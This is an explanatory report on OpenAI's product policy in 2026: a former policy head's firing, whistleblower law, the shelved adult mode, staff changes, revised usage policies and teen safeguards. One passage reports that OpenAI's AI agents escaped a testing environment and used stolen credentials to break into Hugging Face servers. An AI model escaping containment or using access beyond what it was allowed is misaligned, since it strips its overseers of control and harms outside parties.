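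Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has made allegations of this kind in a lawsuit. He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 for pressing it to make its chatbot Grok safer. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), names the manager who fired him and the people he had warned, gives approximate dates for the warnings, and describes a written report he sent to xAI's legal department. According to Kim, the company's safety adviser told him that the manager had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing.

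These are one side's allegations, but xAI can answer them and a court can test them against documents and witnesses. There is no comparable public process in Beiermeister's case. The available evidence is not enough to conclude that she discriminated against anyone, or that OpenAI fired her for opposing adult mode.

### Whether the law protected her objections

Even if OpenAI had fired her purely for opposing adult mode, the firing might have been legal. California employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including a disagreement over a product. If California law covered her employment, she would have needed a specific legal protection to challenge the firing.

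The law most likely to apply is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that it forbids employers to retaliate against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Employees can tell a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, so an internal report can qualify. The section applies even if making such reports is part of the employee's job, which matters for Beiermeister, whose job was to find risks.

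Section 1102.5 covers reports of legal violations. Protection for reporting dangers to public health or safety would be new, according to a separate LawAI commentary. A chatbot that writes erotica for a lonely adult may harm him without breaking any law. If Beiermeister told an executive only that adult mode would make such people dependent on ChatGPT, section 1102.5 probably did not protect her.

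Her concerns about children could have given her a stronger claim. If she reported that OpenAI's systems were producing illegal material, or missing material the company was legally required to report, she would have been describing possible violations. She would also have had an argument if OpenAI had assured parents that teenagers could not reach sexual content while its own tests showed they could, because misleading people about a product can violate consumer protection law. Kim makes a similar argument about xAI's claims that Grok was safe, and he connects his fear that Grok would help people build bombs to a federal law on distributing weapons information.

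Beiermeister would have needed to show only that she had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI broke the law, not prove that it did. But no published account establishes whether she described her concerns in legal terms. Adult mode also had not launched, so some of her objections were about violations that might happen later, and a court might be less willing to protect objections of that kind.

If she made a protected report and OpenAI had mixed motives for firing her, California's rules on proof would help her. She would first have to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. It could win by showing that it dismissed every manager who had behaved as she allegedly did, even if an executive was also glad to see her leave.

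California's newer AI law, SB 53, had only just taken effect when OpenAI fired her. Its whistleblower protections began on 1 January 2026 and cover employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Beiermeister may have qualified, because her team's work included biological and cyber misuse. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, although a court could read it more narrowly.

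Her objections to sexual content almost certainly did not qualify. SB 53 protects these employees when they report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

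- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A sexual conversation is none of these. The harm must also come from a single incident, which would be an obstacle even if adult mode contributed to the suicides of 60 people in different cities over a year. Employees can also report violations of SB 53, such as false statements about catastrophic risks, but a misleading claim about an age gate would not be such a violation.

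Whistleblower advocates had wanted a broader law. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts covered contractors and board members, but that late amendments narrowed who could qualify and what they could report. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that protecting too many people could let some use the law unfairly against companies and expose trade secrets.

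New York's existing law is broader. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. Under that law, Beiermeister could have argued that warning about adult users' mental health was protected.

### The three researchers fired in autumn 2026

OpenAI faced a similar dispute about nine months later. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that by 1 October 2026 the company had dismissed three researchers, saying an investigation had found they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

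The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They challenged the company's account in a letter to its safety oversight groups, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

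As with Beiermeister, OpenAI accused the researchers of misconduct, denied any connection with their concerns and gave the public few details. But it announced that it had investigated them, and they gave long accounts of their side under their own names. Beiermeister's denial is one sentence long, and the argument that OpenAI retaliated against her has come from other people.

The accusation against Beiermeister is also less closely related to safety work than the accusations against the researchers. An investigator could decide whether she had discriminated against a colleague without discussing adult mode, but the researchers' alleged misconduct may have been part of their safety work. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. That July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped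 from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. So he and OpenAI might agree on what he told METR and disagree only about whether he had permission. Balesni's work on keeping AI systems monitorable also raised the question of what staff could share outside the company. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details first.

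The researchers' concerns about AI agents were much closer to the subject of SB 53 than Beiermeister's objections to erotica. Even so, the Hugging Face break-in would count as a catastrophic risk only if it could have led to harm on the scale the law requires. SB 53 also covers only reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A researcher could therefore be protected for warning a manager about a dangerous model but not for giving the same warning to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when OpenAI had invited METR in.

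## Why did OpenAI shelve adult mode after she had left?

OpenAI kept working on adult mode for more than two months after it fired Beiermeister. It postponed the feature in early March 2026, and on 26 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. By then employees, investors and a panel of outside advisers had objected, and OpenAI was cutting other consumer products to focus on tools for work. Safety objections alone had not stopped the project in January, so the change in business priorities probably explains much of the timing.

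### The Expert Council

The outside advisers belonged to the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which OpenAI introduced on 14 October 2025, hours before Altman promised erotica. The council began with eight members, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, but a later copy of the company's announcement, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), lists only six:

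- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies how social media affects young people's mental health.
- Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI studies how AI affects children's cognitive and emotional development.
- Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech uses computational methods to study technology and mental health.
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College designs digital games for mental health.
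- David Mohr of Northwestern University studies how technology can prevent and treat depression and anxiety.
- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, used to run the California Endowment, a health foundation.

OpenAI asked the council to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy ways of using AI, and planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings. The company had already consulted many of the members informally about parental controls, including which ones to build first and how to word the alerts that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI wanted to build those controls, and the experts helped improve them. Adult mode was harder for the council to advise on because its members objected to the feature itself.

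They had no vote on launches. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

### The January warning

OpenAI briefed the council on its plans for adult mode in January 2026, the month it fired Beiermeister. The published accounts don't establish which came first. All the members objected, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by The Decoder. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would find ways around the age checks.

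One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as a lover may tell it about suicidal thoughts before telling a friend, and OpenAI had admitted the previous August that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

The Decoder wrote that the council "voted" against adult mode, while Engadget said only that its members were unanimous in their warning. Even a formal vote would not have bound the company.

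OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to proceed despite their concerns, and it kept working on the feature. The company had also promised to share the results of the council's work, but the public learned about this warning from the Journal in March.

### From a delay to an indefinite hold

In early March, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch adult mode in the first quarter. A spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). That work included making ChatGPT more intelligent, personal and proactive. OpenAI still planned to release the feature. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*, the company said it still believed in "treating adults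 like adults" but that "getting the experience right will take more time".

According to NDTV's summary of the Journal's reporting, people familiar with the discussions agreed that other products were competing for attention, but they also mentioned caution inside the company and unsolved technical problems.

The Financial Times reported on 26 March that OpenAI had shelved the feature, known internally as "Citron mode", after debating whether to scrap it. A spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold" with no release date, according to Business Today (2026). The company said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) reported that the company also wanted to focus on its core productivity tools and drop "side quests". OpenAI told the news agency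 AFP that it had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

The first of these reasons fits badly with Altman's statement in October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could safely relax most restrictions. Five months later, the company said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment. Altman may have meant emergencies such as suicidal crises, rather than slow dependence on a chatbot. But in that case he promised erotica before OpenAI had properly studied one of its most obvious risks.

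### Staff and advisers

Some employees doubted that an erotic chatbot fit OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to his decision to leave. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections," he said. His resignation suggests he felt strongly, but it doesn't show that his objections changed anyone's mind. Employees had been raising similar worries for months while the work continued.

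The same is true of the council. Its January warning did not persuade OpenAI to stop, although the research the company announced in March was about emotional attachment, one of the council's two main concerns. The warning may also have had more influence after the Journal published it. OpenAI could no longer overrule its advisers in private, and anyone who sued over harm from adult mode could point out that the company's own experts had predicted it.

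### Trouble with the model and the age checks

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was difficult. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), when engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes involving bestiality and incest, which the engineers had trouble filtering out.

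As with stories about children, a filter would have to account for details from much earlier, such as two characters being introduced as brother and sister on the first page.

A second technical problem was that the age checks were still misclassifying minors. Business Today reported that adult mode would probably also have required users to verify that they were over 18, which would have made those errors less important.

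There is fairly good evidence that technical trouble mattered. Both newspapers reported it, citing people familiar with the project, and it explains why OpenAI missed several launch dates while it still wanted the feature. But technical trouble is normally a reason to keep working on a product, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped setting dates.

### Investors and lawsuits

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Sexual images users had made with Grok added to their concern. The Next Web suggested that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

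That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The reports don't identify the investors or describe anyone threatening to withhold money, and OpenAI had announced $110 billion in new investment only the month before. Investors had more influence over OpenAI's preparations for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, when the company would have had to explain adult mode to a much larger group of buyers. Gus Hurwitz, a technology law specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that this was a bad time to frighten potential investors with legal or political uncertainty. He saw the shelving as "simply a pure business decision".

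The commercial case for adult mode had also weakened. Altman had announced it amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). By March, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, but only 50 million consumers paid for a subscription. OpenAI was also competing harder with Anthropic for business customers, who want software that writes code and handles office work. Erotica might have kept some consumers using ChatGPT for longer, but it would not have helped OpenAI win business customers.

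OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. The week it shelved adult mode, OpenAI listed these cases among its main business risks in a financial document for investors, The Next Web reported. One suit claimed that ChatGPT had turned from a man's friend and confidante into a "frighteningly effective suicide coach", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children and teenagers.

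No one at OpenAI has publicly linked the lawsuits to the decision, so the evidence for a link is circumstantial. The suits were about people who became attached to a chatbot, and adult mode could have made such attachments stronger. Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told Axios that public pressure over child safety and mental health had been growing since Altman's announcement. Her explanation is compatible with Hurwitz's, since public pressure and lawsuits are also business risks.

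### The week OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March, two days before the Financial Times report, OpenAI announced it was closing Sora. Disney then withdrew from a planned $1 billion investment tied to a licensing deal for its characters. OpenAI also scaled back Instant Checkout, which let people shop inside ChatGPT. It wanted to combine more of its products into a single "super app" for work.

These cuts are the best evidence that OpenAI's stated focus on core products was more than an excuse. Nobody had warned that Instant Checkout would make lonely users emotionally attached to ChatGPT, yet OpenAI retreated from it at about the same time. Sora is a less exact comparison because it used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, whereas adult mode would have produced only text. Shelving adult mode would mainly have saved staff time and avoided trouble.

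The order of events also suggests that business priorities mattered. In January, OpenAI knew that its council and some employees opposed adult mode, but it pressed on. By late March it was cutting products that had little to do with erotica. Adult mode might have survived, even with its technical problems, if it had been harmless or if OpenAI had expected a large profit from it. But it was risky, and some investors thought it was not very valuable.

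### Paused or dropped?

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled adult mode or only paused it. Axios reported that OpenAI had "nixed" it, while Engadget wrote both that the company had "abandoned" its plans and that the feature was "on hold". Sriram reported for Reuters that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely.

OpenAI said adult mode was "on hold" and that it would make a product decision after its research, so it did not commit to either releasing or cancelling the feature. For anyone waiting to use it, the pause differed little from a cancellation, because OpenAI gave no deadline for the research and did not say what result would be good enough to restart the project. The statement was a retreat from early March, when OpenAI had still described the feature as coming.

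### Did product policy have a part in the decision?

None of the reports on the shelving mentions a role for the product policy team. They refer to "staff", "employees" or people familiar with the matter, some of whom may have worked in product policy. TechSpot (2026) came closest to making a connection by mentioning Beiermeister's opposition and dismissal as background, but it did not report that her arguments had influenced the decision.

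Her reported concerns match the problems OpenAI ran into. The council also warned about harm to users and access by teenagers, and the engineers' trouble with illegal scenarios was closely related to her doubts about the controls on child-exploitation content. This suggests she had judged the product well. It is much weaker evidence that she led OpenAI to shelve it, because experts on young people's mental health would have thought of the same dangers without her.

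Beiermeister may have persuaded colleagues who kept arguing against adult mode after she left. Or OpenAI's executives may have dismissed her objections and later reached a similar conclusion for commercial reasons. Internal messages from February and March could show which happened, but none have become public.

### Where adult mode stood by December 2026

OpenAI had not announced a launch or a new date for adult mode by early December 2026. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a September column in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica. The column was about the plan from the previous October and its repeated delays, although the headline described OpenAI as considering an adult option.

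No similar feature under another name had become public either. OpenAI could loosen ChatGPT's behaviour without a new feature, since the Model Spec had allowed erotica in appropriate contexts as early as February 2025. An ordinary model update could make ChatGPT slightly more willing to write a sex scene in a novel, and outsiders might notice only by comparing its answers before and after the update.

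The company did go ahead with the other half of its plan to treat adults and teenagers differently. On 18 August 2026, it began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and tried to enrol them automatically, according to *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026). The new version tightened the limits on explicit sexual content for users aged 13 to 17. It also stopped ChatGPT from suggesting that it had personal feelings for them, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026).

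Elgan argued that OpenAI had shown it could make ChatGPT less harmful and was choosing not to do so for adults. The council's warning about emotional dependence applied to adults too, although they might reasonably object to some of the teenage limits, such as those on violence in fiction. Shelving erotica removed only one possible cause of that dependence. About one in five American adults had already used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to Brigham Young University research cited by Axios. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios she expected smaller companies to serve people who wanted more explicit conversations than OpenAI would offer.

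## What have the team and its rules become since January 2026?

By early December 2026, eleven months after firing Beiermeister, OpenAI had not publicly named a successor. Someone may still hold the job, since companies often promote from within without announcing it, and OpenAI named no permanent successor to Willner in 2023 either. In its 2026 postings for youth, cybersecurity and advisory roles in product policy, OpenAI does not identify the team's head or the executive above that person. Fuller placed the team in the strategy organisation in July 2025, but it is unclear whether it is still there.

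Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reported another appointment that January. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, had become vice president of global policy. She did not replace Beiermeister, since global policy mostly concerns governments, not the rules for using ChatGPT. The appointment is easy to mistake for a replacement because their titles are similar and OpenAI announced O'Leary's hiring within two weeks of Beiermeister's dismissal.

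### Who might hear the team's advice

Whoever leads the team has dealt with changing executives. In April Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, began a planned several weeks of medical leave, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, filled in for her on products and then formally took over product strategy, as The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future* reported. OpenAI still expected Simo to return at that point, but she stepped down in July.

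Brockman put Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, in charge of a central product team, and moved Nick Turley from running ChatGPT to the division that serves businesses. An objection to a new ChatGPT feature would therefore probably go to Sottiaux first and then to Brockman. A product policy manager who had spent two years earning Turley's trust would have to build that trust again with someone else.

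Brockman would also be judging objections to his own product strategy. Simo had the same conflict, since she ran the business that wanted to launch the products, so the team may still get as fair a hearing as it did before her exit, though different arguments may now be persuasive. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), Brockman was assembling leaders he hoped would take OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. A warning that an agent might wire a company's money to a fraudster is more relevant to that goal than a warning about lonely adults.

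OpenAI also reorganized its safety teams in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* relayed a Wired report that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics said a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

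Kolter had not counted product policy among the safety teams, so the merger probably didn't change who product policy reports to, but it could still affect the team through the safety staff it works with. Suppose product policy and safety systems both think a new agent needs another month of testing. The safety staff now have to persuade an executive who is also responsible for research, and if they fail, product policy loses its best-informed ally. But if Chen's plan works, the safety staff will learn about a model's problems during training and can warn product policy sooner. Earlier warning would have been useful with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which product policy may never have reviewed.

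More people left in August. Brad Lightcap, formerly the chief operating officer, announced his departure in the same week as the head of ethics, the head of safety and the chief futurist, Axios reported. The head of safety was presumably Heidecke, whose exit Engadget had covered a month earlier. OpenAI had created the title of chief futurist for Joshua Achiam in February, when it disbanded the Mission Alignment team he led. None of them is known to have had a veto over launches, but a product policy manager could have asked them for support in an argument with the people building a product.

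Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, was also leaving. She had been covering for both Lightcap and Simo, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). Her replacement, Dali Rajic, came from the security company Wiz to speed up growth. A sales chief may have reason to support product policy, because clear rules help to close sales. A bank considering OpenAI's agents, for example, will want to know what stops one from approving loans on its own.

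All this is inference from job titles, and a reviewer's influence often depends more on whom the executives trust.

### New people and new jobs

OpenAI has hired at least two well-known specialists for the team. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* reported that John Buckley had joined product policy to lead child safety policy and support work on young people's wellbeing. He previously headed child rights and safety at the LEGO Group, and before that worked on child safety at Google, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The article is undated, but Buckley praised principles for under-18s that OpenAI added to the Model Spec in December 2025, so the announcement came after that.

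The same article covered the hiring of Brian Fishman, who ran Facebook's work on counterterrorism and dangerous organisations and then co-founded Cinder, which makes software for trust and safety teams. At OpenAI he works to stop people from using AI to commit violence or manipulate politics. Like Willner and Fuller, both men learned the job at large social networks.

Less prominent job postings suggest the team was still organising itself. On 23 February, thirteen days after Beiermeister's dismissal became public, OpenAI advertised for a program manager to strengthen the team's "operational backbone". In July it sought a youth policy manager for a wider task than banning harmful uses, which was to write standards for how products are designed and launched for young people, including on privacy, learning and family involvement.

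The most unusual vacancy, *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, is for someone to run experiments and analyse data from OpenAI's products to find out how AI affects people's wellbeing, social connections and decisions. The scientist could, for instance, make ChatGPT slightly less affectionate for a random group of users, then ask them and other users a few months later how often they see friends. When OpenAI shelved adult mode in March, it said it lacked evidence about erotic chats and emotional attachment. The scientist's work could supply some, although it is unclear whether OpenAI created the job for that purpose.

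The team also wants someone to bring outside experts into its decisions, at a salary of $302,000 to $335,000. That range starts above the top of the cyber policy manager's, so the post is fairly senior. The person hired would set up and run advisory councils, arrange research with universities, brief senior leaders and track how outside advice affects decisions. The posting lists Codex among the products and omits Sora, which suggests that OpenAI wrote the posting after announcing Sora's closure in March.

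The new posting shows that OpenAI wants regular outside advice and has given product policy the job of organising it. Fuller had said that the company kept its group of advisers small because anyone it consulted often would expect to be paid. The posting includes contracts and budgets, so OpenAI now seems more willing to pay.

The job posting does not show that advisers will have more power than the Expert Council had when it unanimously opposed adult mode. The duties include no vote on launches, and OpenAI does not promise to publish the advice or answer it. An employee would decide when to consult outsiders, so a team in a hurry might not consult them. The most useful duty may be the record-keeping, because if OpenAI overruled its advisers again, someone inside the company would have to write down what became of their advice. But the posting only describes a plan, and OpenAI has not announced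 who got the job or which councils that person will run.

### The usage policies of November 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its usage policies on 21 October 2026, and it took effect on 20 November. It was the first revision listed in the changelog since the October 2025 version, which Beiermeister very likely oversaw. The table compares the two.

| Subject | October 2025 | November 2026 |
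|---|---|---|
| Reselling access to models | No specific rule | OpenAI must approve the service first |
| Police and security work | Approval needed for national security and intelligence | Approval also needed for law enforcement |
| High-stakes automation | No automated "decisions" without human review in 13 listed areas | No automated "actions" without human review; the listed areas are only examples |
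| Professional advice | No "provision" of advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved | No AI tools that give "others" such advice unless a professional is involved |
| Sexual content and minors | Bans on abuse material, grooming, exposure to sexual content and sexual roleplay | The same, plus sextortion, sexualising children and anything else that supports abuse |
| Sexual content for adults | No general ban | No general ban |
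| Training rival models | Not in this document | Banned in detail |

The approval rule for resellers covers any service that lets other people use OpenAI's models directly, such as a website where subscribers can choose between several companies' chatbots. A travel app that uses a model to plan trips doesn't need approval but still has to follow the other rules, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explained.

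When thousands of people use a model through one reseller, OpenAI may see only one customer account. It can't easily warn or ban a user who keeps asking for malware, so it has to rely on the reseller to do so. OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval in October 2022, but four years later it has brought prior approval back for the customers whose users are hardest for it to monitor.

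**Police and security work.** A police department that wants a model to summarise witness statements now needs OpenAI's approval, which the October 2025 text did not require. OpenAI also added principles it had already published elsewhere. Security customers must keep people responsible for high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and may not use the tools for mass domestic surveillance. Any exception OpenAI grants applies only to the approved partner and use.

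In the rule on high-stakes automation, the change from "decisions" to "actions" matters because agents now do things as well as recommend them. Under the old wording, a landlord could not let a model choose tenants without anyone checking. The new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services, including the user's own. A man who lets an agent file his visa application without reading it may be breaking the rule.

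**Professional advice.** This rule, by contrast, became narrower. After the October 2025 revision, many people wrongly believed that they could no longer ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms. The rule now covers people who build or offer AI tools that advise others, so it clearly doesn't apply to someone asking about a rash on her arm. But it may also not apply to a man who sells tenants legal letters written by ChatGPT, because he is offering letters rather than an AI tool. OpenAI also forbade customers to imply that an AI holds professional credentials.

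All of this is hard to find in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarises the revision in four points. The update doesn't name the change to professional advice, though OpenAI may have meant to include it under "requirements for high-stakes uses".

**Rival models.** The ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes covers using them to write training data or score another model's answers, and trying to extract their hidden reasoning. OpenAI argued that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, since a copy might help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, whether or not the copy is safe.

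**Minors.** OpenAI split its rules on young people into one group about sexual abuse and another about how teenagers use its products. The ban on grooming now also names sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of a victim. Much of the rest is rewording. For example, OpenAI had already told customers in October 2025 not to sexualise anyone under 18, but in the introduction to the list. The older text also banned "underaged access to age-restricted goods or activities", which a teenager might have broken by asking where to buy beer without identification. The new text bans promoting or facilitating such goods to minors, which shifts the blame slightly towards the seller.

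The revision did not change the rules on adult sexual content. Both versions ban sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, and neither bans erotica as such. OpenAI could therefore revive adult mode, which it had shelved seven months earlier, without rewriting the document.

OpenAI published the revision under its own name. According to Fuller, the product policy team owns the usage policies, so it probably drafted much of the text, but its part in any particular change is unknown.

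### New limits for teenagers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which had advised OpenAI on parental controls a year earlier. The assessment used more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

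ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay in those tests, so the protection closest to the adult mode dispute worked. But no parent received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to alert parents only when they see acute distress, and they may have judged some of the scripted conversations less serious, but that is a weak excuse for missing all of them. Parents who have linked accounts will reasonably assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

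On 30 October, OpenAI announced further limits, this time about violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looked harmless. ChatGPT may no longer tell a 15-year-old writing a heist story how a burglar gets past an alarm. OpenAI accepted that drawback because it can't reliably tell this teenager from one who is planning a break-in.

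Under new limits, ChatGPT will give everyone, including adults, less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is easy to find elsewhere. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, but people can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. OpenAI wrote that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", which is a clear exception to Altman's principle of treating adults like adults. The limits will make ChatGPT less useful to criminologists, but they work equally well when OpenAI has guessed someone's age wrong.

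OpenAI's age prediction system now also keeps checking new signals and can move someone into the teenage version later, according to Constantin. This should help with the 16-year-old whose account looked adult at first, if her behaviour later suggests her age. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on seriously hurting another person, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

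It is unclear which team was responsible for these limits. Buckley and Fishman, whose jobs cover children and violence, are on the product policy team. But the model policy team decides how models should answer, and OpenAI lists teen safety among that team's main subjects.

### Child abuse material

On 16 November, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers and support for police investigators. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announced messages that interrupt people behaving harmfully and direct them to help. Someone who looks for such material may get a warning or temporary suspension, and repeated violations can lead to a permanent ban, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026).

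The argument for a warning is that some people will stop if offered help early, while someone who only loses an account can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A warning may still seem too mild for this offence, and OpenAI would need to show how many people stop after one and how many just become more careful.

OpenAI's guidance for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, is more practical. It advises app makers to decide in advance who reviews reports, who can act against a user and how to escalate an urgent case. It also suggests working with hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which have experience recognising abuse material.

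Beiermeister had reportedly doubted that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were effective enough. The new measures address the same problem and suggest that OpenAI saw room for improvement. But they are weak evidence that she was right about its 2025 safeguards, because a company with good safeguards would also keep adding to them.

### Reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. The company also didn't say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. The number may not have risen at all. If it did, the cause could be that more users were planning violence or that OpenAI had lowered its threshold for referrals.

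OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police had been at issue since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because the company had banned the future attacker but did not contact the police. In April 2026, two months after the shooting, OpenAI published a description of its policy. The company still refers cases that show an imminent and credible risk to others, but a user does not have to spell out a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review what the automated systems flag. With this flexible test, OpenAI should catch more real plans, but it will also report more people who were only venting or writing fiction.

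OpenAI claimed that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, as Rijo described it, was about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released on 13 August with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

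The lawyer's point matters because a threat can look different if the chatbot had suggested a violent story. If the man was in custody until 13 August, the police arrested him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made that referral before July. The better-documented of its two examples is therefore not one of the 200.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, covering violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. Rijo noted that OpenAI had not committed to publishing particular figures, such as the number of banned accounts or the error rate of age prediction. Like the regular mental health figures Adler had wanted, the reports will show a trend only if OpenAI reports the same measures each time, even when the results are embarrassing. The first report covers July to December 2026, but OpenAI planned to start introducing its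 new limits on violence in November, so the report will include only a few weeks of evidence about them.
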